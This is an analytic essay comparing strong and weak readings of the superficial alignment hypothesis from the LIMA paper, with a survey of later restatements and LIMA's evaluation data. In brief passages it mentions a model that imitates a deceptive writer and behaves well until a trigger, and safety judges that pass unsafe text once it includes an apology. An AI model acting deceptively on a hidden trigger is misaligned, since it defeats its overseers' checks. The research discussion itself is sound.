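# Strong and weak formulations of the superficial alignment hypothesis

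## What the hypothesis says and how its two claims relate

The superficial alignment hypothesis says that a large language model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text, and that the later work of turning it into a helpful assistant mostly teaches it how to phrase and lay out an answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, a 2023 paper from Meta AI. Their evidence was a model, also called LIMA, which they tuned on only 1,000 example answers. Human judges often rated its replies as good as those of the leading products of April 2023. Researchers have argued about the hypothesis ever since, partly because people tend to treat its two claims, one about pretraining and one about what comes afterwards, as a single claim.

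### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) at every position in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody marks any answer as good or bad. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than replying to it.

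Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a 2024 Meta model. The model completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Both outputs contained the fact but differed in everything around it, and examples like this give the hypothesis much of its appeal.

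Post-training covers all the training between the two. In 2023, most developers followed the recipe in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models. It begins with instruction tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model trains on these pairs with the same next-token objective as before. In preference training, which comes next, labelers rank several of the model's outputs for one prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output they would prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Instruction tuning pushes the model, token by token, towards one given answer, while preference training, as Lambert points out, works on whole responses, and it also shows the model which kinds of response to avoid. Together they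 make up alignment tuning, the part of post-training that makes a base model answer as an assistant.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a further kind of post-training, became prominent only after *LIMA*. The model attempts maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests, and a program rewards the successful attempts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete pipeline that includes this method. The base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens of selected code, maths and question-answering data, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to handle long documents. Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable problems followed. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues described just two stages, pretraining followed by a stage of instruction tuning and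 reinforcement learning, which was a fair description of how a chat model was trained in early 2023.

### The wording in LIMA

Zhou and colleagues word their hypothesis differently in different parts of the paper. In the abstract, they conclude that "almost all knowledge in large language models is learned during pretraining", and that limited instruction data is enough to get high-quality output. They do not mention capabilities there, so a reader who takes "knowledge" to mean facts could accept this conclusion and still think that models learn to solve hard maths problems in post-training.

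LIMA's introduction gives a more cautious version of the hypothesis, that alignment "can be a simple process" in which the model learns a style or format for interacting with users and so exposes knowledge and abilities it already has. "Can be" makes this a claim about what is possible, and one good model tuned on 1,000 examples is strong evidence for it. This version leaves open whether the much larger tuning efforts behind GPT-4 or Claude taught those models something more than style or format.

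The formal definition, in the paper's second section, lacks the introduction's caution. It holds that a model acquires what it knows and can do "almost entirely during pretraining", and that the role of alignment is to teach the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use in its replies to people. This definition covers capabilities as well as knowledge, and it describes what alignment does teach, whereas the introduction described what might be enough for it to teach. A base model can produce many kinds of text, such as news reports, forum quarrels, recipes and code, each with some probability. The "subdistribution" is the part of that range that looks like a helpful reply, and the tuned model keeps to it. On this view, tuning selects among things that the model could already write, and adds nothing to them.

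The LIMA experiment supports the version of the hypothesis in the paper's introduction better than the one in its definition. It can show that light tuning is enough for a certain quality of chat, but not that heavier tuning, by other people and on other data, taught only format.

A prediction directly follows the definition. If the hypothesis is correct "and alignment is largely about learning style", then "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a base model. The prediction depends mostly on the second condition, because knowing that a skill dates from pretraining doesn't establish how many examples it takes to bring the skill out reliably. Predicting that a small dataset is enough also requires the claim that tuning teaches style and the unstated assumption that a model can learn style from few examples.

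The strong formulation is that nearly all of a model's knowledge and skill come from pretraining. The weak formulation is that alignment tuning mainly teaches response format and style. The small-data corollary is the prediction that a rather small set of examples is enough to tune a base model. Zhou and colleagues use none of these names, and "strong" and "weak" are analytic conveniences with no settled meaning in the literature. Readers may wrongly infer from them that anyone who accepts the strong formulation must also accept the weak one.

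### What a small dataset can show

Zhou and colleagues cite *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) in support of the corollary, but its results give only mixed support. Kirstain and colleagues trained 7,680 versions of T5, a Google language model, at four sizes from 77 million to 3 billion parameters, using 12 tasks and between 32 and 2,048 examples per task. When the model had to answer trivia questions from memory, more examples made little difference. The 800-million-parameter model scored 12.0 on a trivia test after 32 examples and 10.7 after 2,048. When the model was given a passage containing the answer, the same increase in examples raised the score from 39.4 to 78.9.

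The trivia result agrees with the strong formulation, at least for facts and for models of that time. It is harder to tell whether the reading result does. Kirstain and colleagues conjecture that tasks with a restricted set of possible answers have "solving strategies", and that a model can learn these from little data. They give the example of a question about the capital of Micronesia. A model with no stored answer fails if it must supply the name itself, but if the options are Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir, it can rule out the two famous capitals and guess between the others. If the conjecture is right, a few hundred examples taught the model this skill of elimination.

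Success with a small dataset does not establish that the model already had the skill, because a skill it can learn from a few examples will produce much the same learning curve. Zhou and colleagues do not address this possibility when they report that 30 example dialogues greatly improved LIMA's conversation, and infer that such capabilities were learned during pretraining and "can be invoked through limited supervision".

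Work on newer models has the same gap. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay by the textbook's author, contrasts supervised tuning on up to 14.3 million maths examples with reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts. Reinforcement learning reached far higher scores, and the essay takes this as the best case yet that the ability was latent in the base model. It may have been, but in reinforcement learning the model makes many attempts at each prompt and gets a reward for each attempt, so a few thousand prompts can provide much more training signal than a few thousand written answers. The essay concedes that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

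Failure of the corollary would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a base model needs a million examples to become a good assistant. Tuning may have taught it new skills, or it may have taught only a style that takes many examples to learn. The second could happen if the style includes preferences that people find hard to put into words, and the strong formulation could then still be true.

### Five words without definitions

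Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the hypothesis never defines "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", and that supporters and critics have each supplied their own readings. They therefore restate it in terms of the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. The hypothesis also leaves "almost entirely" and "alignment" undefined.

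"Knowledge" may mean stored facts, or it may include knowing how to do things. The distinction matters because, in the T5 experiments, more examples left recall unchanged but greatly improved performance on other tasks.

The term "capabilities" doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to count as having one. A base model might solve a certain problem once in a hundred attempts, and a tuned version ninety times. If one success in a hundred is enough, then tuning only elicited the capability by making an existing skill more reliable, and the strong formulation is easy to defend. But if a capability requires dependable success, tuning created one, which is a counterexample to the strong formulation. People can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the strong formulation holds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that some critics use a different test, under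 which a model that truly has a capability should reach its best score after very little tuning.

Zhou and colleagues use "style" and "format" interchangeably, but Lambert distinguishes them. Style is the manner of a reply, for example blunt or warm towards someone who is panicking about a presentation, while format is its structure, such as headings and lists. Zhou and colleagues report that many of the answers they wrote for LIMA's training set first acknowledge the question and then answer it, and that this consistent format generally improved performance in preliminary experiments. They guess that it helps the model form a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. If they are right, a change of format made the answers better, so the paper's distinction between format and skill is not a sharp one.

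By 2025, this overlap between format and problem-solving had become common. Ettinger and colleagues train the "Think" versions of Olmo 3 to write a structured thinking trace before every final answer. The trace is a format in the ordinary sense, but it is also where the model works out the problem.

The phrase "almost entirely" implies a share but doesn't specify of what. In 2022, OpenAI based an early form of the idea on compute and data. It argued that InstructGPT's tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, because the tuning used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining and so had little power to teach anything new. Post-training's share has since grown. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning took about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, or 147,000 GPU-hours against 2.8 million for pretraining, and expects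 the share to keep growing at the leading companies. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues count about 9 days of post-training in a total of 56, though some of those days went to repeat runs to choose settings.

The share of the training budget spent on a stage does not measure how much of the model's skill comes from that stage. When the Allen Institute for AI revised the post-training of OLMoE Instruct, a small model from 2024, its average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 with most of the pretraining unchanged, according to Interconnects. One can credit those 13 points to post-training or say that the base model had the potential to score 48 all along, and the hypothesis's phrase "almost entirely" does not settle which description is right.

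"Alignment" means something different in LIMA than in most writing on AI safety. In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues use it for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that fit a model to tasks and to users' preferences. In safety research, it concerns whether a system's conduct and aims are acceptable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid the confusion. The difference affects what counts as evidence. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) trained a model on fictional accounts of AIs that behave well or badly, then tested it for deception, sabotage and similar conduct. Most of the effect faded outside situations close to those accounts. This result concerns alignment in the safety sense, so it bears on LIMA's hypothesis only indirectly.

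Even in LIMA's sense, "alignment" might cover all post-training or only the kind of chat tuning done in 2023. How the strong and weak formulations relate depends on which meaning is used.

### Whether one claim follows from the other

The weak formulation entails the strong one if alignment tuning means all post-training and format is not part of knowledge or skill. Training then consists only of pretraining and alignment tuning. If alignment tuning teaches only format, it adds no knowledge or skill, so the model must have acquired both in pretraining.

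The argument requires post-training to affect only format, but the weak formulation claims only that it mainly does. Nine-tenths of a post-training run's effect might be on format and the rest on a skill that the base model lacked altogether. Whether the strong formulation is still true would then depend on how much that skill counts relative to everything that pretraining supplied, which raises the problem with "almost entirely" again.

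The reverse entailment, from strong to weak, does not hold. For example, a base model might occasionally recheck its solution to a maths problem and catch a mistake. Suppose post-training makes it do so nearly every time, and its scores rise. The model has gained no new skill, so the strong formulation is true of it. But the weak formulation is false, because checking one's work is not a matter of layout or tone, and it changes which problems the model gets right.

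Refusals raise the same problem outside maths. LIMA's training set has 13 prompts with some toxic or malevolent content, and Zhou and colleagues wrote answers that reject the request in part or in full and explain why. A base model's training text contains plenty of refusals, so it could already write one, and tuning changes when it does. That adds no knowledge, but it is odd to call the difference between a refusal and a set of instructions a difference in format. A defender can define "format" broadly enough to include refusing and self-checking, but then the weak formulation hardly rules anything out.

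Some people hold, or nearly hold, the strong claim without the weak one. An Interconnects essay describes reinforcement learning as strengthening behaviours already latent in the pretraining data, which is close to the strong formulation, but says the effect on a model is far from "superficial".

Now suppose that alignment tuning means only chat tuning, that is, instruction tuning and preference training. Neither formulation then entails the other, because a model can also learn things in another part of training. For example, chat tuning might teach a model only manner, and a long run of reinforcement learning on programming problems might then give it a technique that its base model never produced in any number of attempts. The weak formulation would be true of that model and the strong one false. If chat tuning instead teaches the habit of self-checking, perhaps because the example answers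 are full of it, the strong formulation is true and the weak one false.

| What happens after pretraining | Strong formulation | Weak formulation, if alignment means all post-training | Weak formulation, if alignment means chat tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning sets the manner of answering, and training ends | True | True | True |
| Chat tuning makes the model check its work more often | True | False | False |
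| Chat tuning sets the manner; reinforcement learning then makes the model check its work more often | True | False | True |
| Chat tuning sets the manner; reinforcement learning then adds a new skill | False | False | True |

Only the top two rows could apply to a typical chat model of 2023, and in both rows the two readings of "alignment" lead to the same conclusion, so Zhou and colleagues had little reason to choose between them. The bottom two rows describe models that go through reinforcement learning on checkable problems after their chat tuning, as Olmo 3 Think does. For such a model, a study of chat tuning alone provides no evidence about the strong formulation, and proof that reinforcement learning gave the model a new skill would not count against the narrow version of the weak formulation.

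Both claims also assume a clear boundary between pretraining and later training, and that boundary has blurred. Web text has always included question-and-answer threads much like the Stack Exchange posts in LIMA's tuning set. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and thinking traces into midtraining, and saw base-model scores rise before any post-training. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with long reasoning traces in every phase of pretraining, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives a recipe for midtraining on records of AI agents using tools. Ettinger and colleagues count midtraining as part of building the base model, while Interconnects counts it as post-training, so a skill that a model learns in midtraining supports the strong formulation under the first definition and contradicts it under the second.

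## How later authors restated the hypothesis

The wording of the hypothesis has changed since 2023 along with the training methods. The version in a paper from 2025 or 2026 may be a different claim from the one that Zhou and colleagues defined, and an experiment can refute one version without refuting another. Fourteen restatements from 2023 to 2026 show how far the wordings differ, but they are only a sample, so they can't show which wording is most common.

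### A sample of fourteen

Four of the texts investigate the hypothesis directly. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared the tokens that base and tuned models prefer. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tracked benchmark scores as they added tuning data. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the part of tuning that only restyles text. Vergara-Browne and colleagues (2026) redefined the hypothesis before testing it.

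Safety researchers also took up the hypothesis. Qi, Panda and colleagues describe their work in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) as closely related to it. Li and Kim derived a new hypothesis from it in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). The name also appears in *SAFER* (2025), which proposes making models reason about a request before they answer it, and in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, May 2026), which presents a theory of why later tuning undoes safety training.

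*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the "less is more" idea to mathematical reasoning. Pengfei Liu co-wrote both *LIMO* and *LIMA*. The elicitation theory comes from the 2025 essay in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter. The other four texts mention the hypothesis in passing: *OpenScholar* (2024), on a system that answers questions from the scientific literature; *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), on faster text generation; *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges; and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November 2026), a teaching text.

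In the table, "small-data" means the small-data corollary. The corollary is a prediction, not part of the definition, so its absence does not affect the last column.

| Source | Year | Wording | Claims kept | Claims dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, introduction | 2023 | "might simply teach base LLMs to select a subdistribution of data formats" | Weak | Strong |
| Qi and colleagues | 2024 | "only superficially changes the formats of inputs and outputs" | Weak | Strong |
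| Raghavendra and colleagues, list of claims | 2024 | "A model's knowledge is learned entirely during pre-training" | Strong, weak, small-data | None |
| Li and Kim, conference abstract | 2024, revised 2026 | "teaches an otherwise unsafe model to choose the correct reasoning direction" | Weak, for safety only | Strong |
| *OpenScholar*, sample question | 2024 | "learned entirely during pretraining" | Strong; weak, without format | None |
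| Ye and colleagues | 2025 | "can emerge through minimal but precisely orchestrated demonstrations" | Small-data; strong, as a condition | Weak |
| Chen and colleagues | 2025 | "most of its knowledge and abilities" | Strong; weak, without format | None |
| Interconnects | 2025 | "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model" | Strong | Weak |
| *SAFER* | 2025 | "a phenomenon known as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" | None | Strong, weak |
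| *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* | 2025 | "already enough for LLM alignment" (of 1,000 examples) | Weak, small-data | Strong |
| *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* | 2025 | "primarily affects the stylistic format of their outputs" | Strong, weak | None |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues, abstract | 2026 | "learn most of their knowledge during pre-training" | Strong, for knowledge | Weak |
| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | "primarily alters output style rather than core capabilities" | Weak | Strong |
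| *Deep Learning for Physicists* | 2026 | "almost all knowledge in LLMs is acquired during pretraining" | Strong, for knowledge; small-data | Weak |

Only four of the fourteen restatements keep both claims. Of those, only the ones by Raghavendra and colleagues and in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* still mention style or format.

Much of this is ordinary abbreviation and doesn't signal a change in the hypothesis itself. Huang and colleagues give the hypothesis only one sentence in a review of related work. The sentence in *Deep Learning for Physicists* closely follows LIMA's own abstract, which leaves out the same things. Vergara-Browne and colleagues omit the claim about format from their abstract but quote the full definition in the first sentence of their introduction. Lin and colleagues include both claims in their abstract but only the one about format in their introduction.

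Five kinds of change affect what would count as evidence: how much learning an author credits to pretraining, what is learned (knowledge or skill), what "alignment" includes, the standard of success, and whether the claim covers many tasks or all of them.

### Quantity and object

LIMA's definition uses "almost entirely", which allows for exceptions. Raghavendra and colleagues also allow for them in their abstract, with "almost all", but in their list of the claims under test they write that knowledge comes "entirely" from pretraining. Later they write that the model learns "most of its capabilities" in pretraining, and Scale AI's web page about the study also uses "most". The researchers don't comment on these changes. Since the wording becomes both stronger and weaker within one piece of work, loose phrasing is a likelier explanation than a deliberate attempt to set up an easy target.

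Raghavendra and colleagues find that reasoning improves as they add tuning examples, and conclude that capabilities "are not entirely learned during pretraining". That conclusion depends on the word "entirely", since a single new skill from tuning is enough to refute a claim that capabilities are learned entirely in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues had already allowed for some learning during tuning by writing "almost". Refuting their wording would take evidence that tuning's contribution is large compared with pretraining's, which a rising score doesn't measure.

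A sample question in *OpenScholar* has the same mistake of leaving out "almost", but the expert's answer printed below it includes the word. The question also presents the weak formulation as a consequence of the strong one: if knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining, then alignment mostly teaches the model to bring out desirable outputs. The model that learns to check its work is a counterexample to that inference.

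"Most", by contrast, weakens the claim. Chen and colleagues, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues' abstract all use the word without comment. Read literally, the claim would still hold if post-training supplied a third of what a model can do, which makes it much easier to defend than "almost entirely".

Chen and colleagues also test a stronger version of the hypothesis than the one they state. They describe alignment as "primarily" a matter of superficial adjustments, then ask whether it is "purely" superficial and conclude that it is not. Alignment could still be primarily superficial. In their experiments with Llama 2 models, restyling alone recovered more than half of the gain from tuning, with averages of 58% on maths problems and 78% on a test of truthfulness. They report this large superficial share as prominently as the remainder, so the fault is small,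 but anyone who remembers only that alignment is "not entirely superficial" will think the hypothesis did worse than it did.

What a model is said to learn in pretraining matters more than how much of it. The original definition covers knowledge and capabilities. Lin and colleagues narrow this to the knowledge that a model needs to answer users' queries. The restriction is deliberate, since they later call for research into which "knowledge and reasoning capabilities" come from pretraining and which a model must acquire in tuning. Their version is easier to defend than the original because it would still hold if tuning were found to teach reasoning. The same is true of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' abstract and *Deep Learning for Physicists*, although their narrowing seems to be an unintended result of brevity.

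Chen and colleagues define "superficial knowledge" as whatever a model can acquire by restyling its tokens. They extract it by retraining only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of token. This definition makes style a kind of knowledge, and tuning teaches plenty of it. They state the definition openly, and it suits their experiment, but it doesn't fit their introduction's claim that "most" knowledge comes from pretraining, where "knowledge" must mean something else.

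Authors also differ in how they describe what alignment does teach. "Subdistribution of formats" has become "language style", "stylistic format" and "superficial adjustments". The last is close to circular, because it is hard to think of a result that would show a superficial process making adjustments that are not superficial. Lin and colleagues class safety disclaimers as stylistic, along with greetings and linking words. This makes the weak formulation easier to defend, since much of what safety tuning does then counts as style by definition.

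### What counts as alignment

When Zhou and colleagues wrote about alignment, they had in mind the tuning that turns a base model into a general assistant. Raghavendra and colleagues define post-training as tuning a model either to behave like a helpful chatbot or "to excel at a particular domain", and say that people also call this alignment. Under that definition, training a model on 7,500 school maths problems is alignment too, and the hypothesis implies that this training teaches only style. They state their definition but don't say that it is broader than LIMA's. The broader definition makes the hypothesis much easier to refute, because few people would expect training on maths problems to teach mainly style. Vergara-Browne and colleagues extend the term just as far, to cover adapting a model to any task, but they note the change in a footnote.

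Safety papers instead narrow the term. Li and Kim do so explicitly. They observe that earlier alignment studies dealt mainly with general instruction-following and neglected what is distinctive about safety, and they give their proposal its own name. In the conference abstract, they describe safety alignment as teaching a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, which they treat as an implicit two-way classification. This omits the strong formulation completely, since a model could have learned all its chemistry in post-training and still fit the description, provided that safety tuning taught it only when to refuse. Huang and colleagues nevertheless cite Li and Kim's hypothesis as further support for the original. It can support the weak formulation at most, but the citation is consistent with their own account because they restate only that part.

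*SAFER* changes the meaning of "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" without saying so. It uses the term for a weakness rather than for a claim that an experiment could confirm or refute. The weakness is that a model that has begun a reply in the wrong way may carry on into harmful content. *SAFER* cites *LIMA* together with Qi and colleagues, whose work does examine how safety tuning concentrates on the opening tokens of a reply, and it has evidently merged the two ideas.

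*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* restates both formulations accurately but applies them to a different subject, language models that act as safety judges. These judges may wrongly pass an unsafe text as harmless once it includes an apology, and the paper counts this as support for the hypothesis. The effect does show that the judges rely on surface cues, but they could have learned to do so in either pretraining or tuning, so it is little evidence of what each stage contributes.

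### How good, and at which tasks

Zhou and colleagues' small-data corollary in LIMA is that one can "sufficiently" tune a base model with few examples, but they never specify what is sufficient. In Raghavendra and colleagues' list, the corollary becomes the claim that few examples can "saturate a model's performance for a given task", meaning that further examples would bring no improvement. This is the most consequential rewording in the sample, and they don't mention it. A model can be good enough for its users long before it stops improving. Raghavendra and colleagues fit their scores with a power law, a curve that keeps rising as data is added. Any task that follows this curve therefore contradicts their version of the corollary, even if the model does well after the first thousand examples. Testing LIMA's version would still require deciding what score is sufficient.

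Tests of the hypothesis restated with the word "saturate" are testing an added assumption, which Zhou and colleagues never stated, that a model can show a skill fully after a little tuning. The restatement is partly understandable, because one might expect tuning to finish quickly if it only exposes what a model already has, and because "saturate" replaces a vague word with something measurable.

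*MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, an early reply to *LIMA* on the forum LessWrong, applies an even stricter test. It quotes the full definition and judges it by the corollary alone, arguing that the hypothesis "would be falsified if the Corollary was false". But the strong formulation does not depend on the corollary.

The post's own argument against the corollary is that light tuning can't ensure that harmful replies never appear. A base model has learned to imitate harmful and deceptive writers along with everyone else, and a small set of good examples is consistent with a deceptive writer who behaves well until some trigger. A commenter objected that the hypothesis isn't about "ensuring" or "eliminating" anything, and the post's author conceded that Zhou and colleagues might have a much lower standard in mind, such as safe replies 80% of the time. Another commenter pointed out that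 "99.7% aligned" could mean that 997 replies in a thousand are good or, much more strictly, that there is a 99.7% chance that the model will be safe with every possible input. LIMA's experiment provides evidence only about the first reading. The post is right that light tuning has not met the stricter standard, but this does not refute the claim that Zhou and colleagues made.

The formulations also differ in which tasks they cover. LIMA's definition names no tasks, so one can read it as a claim about all tasks or only about chat. The questioner in *OpenScholar* asked whether the hypothesis is true "for all domains, or just for helpfulness". Raghavendra and colleagues' phrase "a given task" suggests that it covers all tasks, in which case a single task where it fails is a counterexample. They end by suggesting that the hypothesis may hold only for tasks about style and formatting. That restriction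 would avoid the counterexamples but leave the hypothesis nearly empty, since tuning on a style task could hardly teach much besides style.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly weaken the hypothesis. In their redefinition, "there exist many complex tasks" to which one can adapt a pretrained model with a short program. This is much safer than a universal claim because it can still be true if some tasks turn out to need a long program. They don't say how many tasks count as "many", and they decline to fix how short the program must be or how high it must score, arguing that no principled cut-off exists. Instead, they study the trade-off between program length and score. Their version is a better basis for a research programme than LIMA's sentence, but it is harder to imagine anyone refuting it outright.

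Ye and colleagues make the broadest claim about tasks, but with conditions. They propose that if pretraining has "comprehensively encoded" a field's knowledge, a few well-made demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning, and that "any sophisticated reasoning capability, no matter how complex, could potentially be activated" this way. The number of examples needed would then depend on how complete the model's knowledge is and how good the examples are, not on how hard the task is. They present this as a new hypothesis, and in a table of contrasts they describe LIMA's achievement as "response format and style adaptation".

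Ye and colleagues argue that their first condition now holds in mathematics. By their count, Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, whereas Llama 2, from 2023, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total. But under these conditions, almost no failure could refute the hypothesis. If 800 examples do not produce good reasoning in some field, a defender can reply that the model's knowledge was incomplete or that the examples were poor, and Ye and colleagues give no way to measure either independently of the result. They also waver on the strong formulation. In the hypothesis itself, they write that reasoning capabilities "emerge" through demonstrations, which is compatible with the model learning something new, but elsewhere in the paper they describe these capabilities as "already latent" in the pretrained model.

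### Lambert's elicitation theory

Lambert's Interconnects essay endorses the hypothesis and rejects it within a few paragraphs. The essay tries to explain why, in early 2025, AI companies were reporting that most of their recent progress came from post-training, on base models that had changed little. Lambert explains this with the elicitation theory, which holds that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours that the base model already has. Lambert compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. A team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then works on aerodynamics and other systems all season, and according to Lambert the best teams gain more within a season than they do from one chassis to the next. On this view, the base model has more potential than early, simple kinds of tuning could bring out.

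Lambert writes that the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is "another name" for the elicitation theory. Lambert then quotes LIMA's definition and corollary in full, says the paper gets some important intuitions "right but for the wrong reasons", and a few paragraphs later calls the hypothesis wrong. If the hypothesis Lambert calls wrong were the same claim as the one equated with the elicitation theory, Lambert would be calling that theory wrong too.

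Lambert's two remarks are consistent if the first is about the strong formulation and the second about the weak one, and his reasons fit this reading. He argues that the hypothesis is wrong for the same reason that people are wrong to think post-training is "just for vibes". Developers can take a base model with no post-training, apply reinforcement learning to some maths problems, and get a model that writes out its full reasoning and scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. This is an objection to the idea that tuning mainly teaches style, but not to the idea that the ability came from pretraining, which Lambert goes on to defend.

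Lambert also disputes the small-data corollary. He grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but says these gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities, which is why Meta would not train its own Llama chat models on LIMA's dataset alone. A footnote applies the same criticism to *LIMO*. He says excellent post-training in industry uses roughly a million instruction-tuning prompts, a thousand times as many as LIMA, and describes that as "only" a million. So one can believe that post-training mostly elicits what a model already learned and still expect it to need a lot of data.

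Manning, which publishes Lambert's textbook, makes the same division in its online summaries of the first chapter. It describes the hypothesis as the claim that most alignment is style and takes few examples, and reports the chapter's conclusion that this is misleading. Another version of the summary separately presents the elicitation view, that base models already contain a lot of knowledge and capability. These are a publisher's paraphrases, so they count for less than the essay, but they show that the strong formulation can be left out of the hypothesis entirely and presented under a different name.

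"Another name" still overstates the match. Lambert describes elicitation as "all we are doing" in post-training, but also accepts, with reference to Raghavendra and colleagues, that post-training can teach a model new skills. When it is unclear whether a skill is new, Lambert thinks it is often safer to assume that the model encountered it in pretraining. Lambert also considers eliciting skills far more efficient than teaching them for now, but allows that this may eventually change. These remarks make a claim about which approach currently works better and a working assumption about where skills come from, whereas the strong formulation is a factual claim about their origin. Someone could accept all of Lambert's practical advice and remain undecided about whether the strong formulation is true.

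Lambert also defines "superficial" differently from Chen and colleagues. In Chen and colleagues' example, a tuned model works through a sum in numbered steps where the base model gives a wrong total. They define that step-by-step structure as superficial because retraining the last layer is enough to produce it. Lambert treats the long chain of thought as a behaviour, with style operating on top of it. A few numbered lines from a Llama 2 chat model are very different from the reasoning of a 2025 model, but whether either counts against the weak formulation depends on which definition one adopts.

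Vergara-Browne and colleagues group Lambert with Raghavendra and colleagues as critics who expect a model's scores to saturate early if the model already has the capability. This description fits Raghavendra and colleagues, who use the word "saturate" in their list of claims. But it misrepresents Lambert's position, because under the elicitation theory a base model can have an ability that takes a great deal of post-training to bring out.

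## Human and model judges comparing chat answers

All these restatements go back to a single paper, whose main evidence was human preferences. In spring 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two chat replies to the same prompt was better. One reply came from LIMA and the other from one of five rival systems.

LIMA is LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without any preference training. Of these examples, 600 came from Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 answers themselves. They selected for style as well as quality. For example, they excluded Stack Exchange answers that were under 1,200 characters, used the first person or referred to other people's answers, because an assistant wouldn't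 write that way.

The test used 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and the rest written by a second group of the paper's authors. Crowd workers chose the better of two replies or answered that neither was significantly better. LIMA's abstract counts those ties together with LIMA's wins, which gives 43% against GPT-4 and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The LessWrong post *MetaAI* objects to combining them and lists the wins and losses separately. The ties in this table are what remains after subtracting those wins and losses from the total.

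| Rival | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The objection is fair for GPT-4, which won about three times as often as it lost. But LIMA beat two of the other models even without counting ties, and it's still surprising that 1,000 examples were enough for that.

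Zhou and colleagues present the experiment as a measure of how much pretraining matters relative to later training. Only the comparison with Alpaca can measure this, because only Alpaca had the same base model as LIMA. They made Alpaca by tuning LLaMA 65B on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and it lost to LIMA by two to one. The other four models differed from LIMA in both pretraining and tuning, and a win rate can't separate the effects of the two.

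The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's replies without comparing them to another model's. Of these, 25 were excellent and 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. Of 20 replies to prompts unlike anything in the tuning set, 9 were excellent and 4 failed. The sample is small, but LIMA doesn't seem to have just copied the kinds of answer it was tuned on.

### Sixteen times the data, and thirty dialogues

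Zhou and colleagues tested whether more examples would help by tuning a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers. ChatGPT graded the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The score stayed flat even when the training set was 16 times larger. In a separate comparison with the training set fixed at 2,000 examples, removing the filters for quality and style lowered the score by half a point.

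The grading instructions explain part of this result. A reply that is complete, detailed and insightful but badly organised gets a 5. To get a 6, it must explicitly use headings, bullet points or numbered lists. None of the six descriptions mentions whether the reply is correct, so a model that made fewer mistakes after training on more data would not be expected to score higher if its replies were just as full and tidy as before. The flat line is good evidence that presentation stops improving early, at least for one small model and one source of data, but it is poor evidence that nothing else was improving. Later work with benchmarks found that scores did keep rising with more data.

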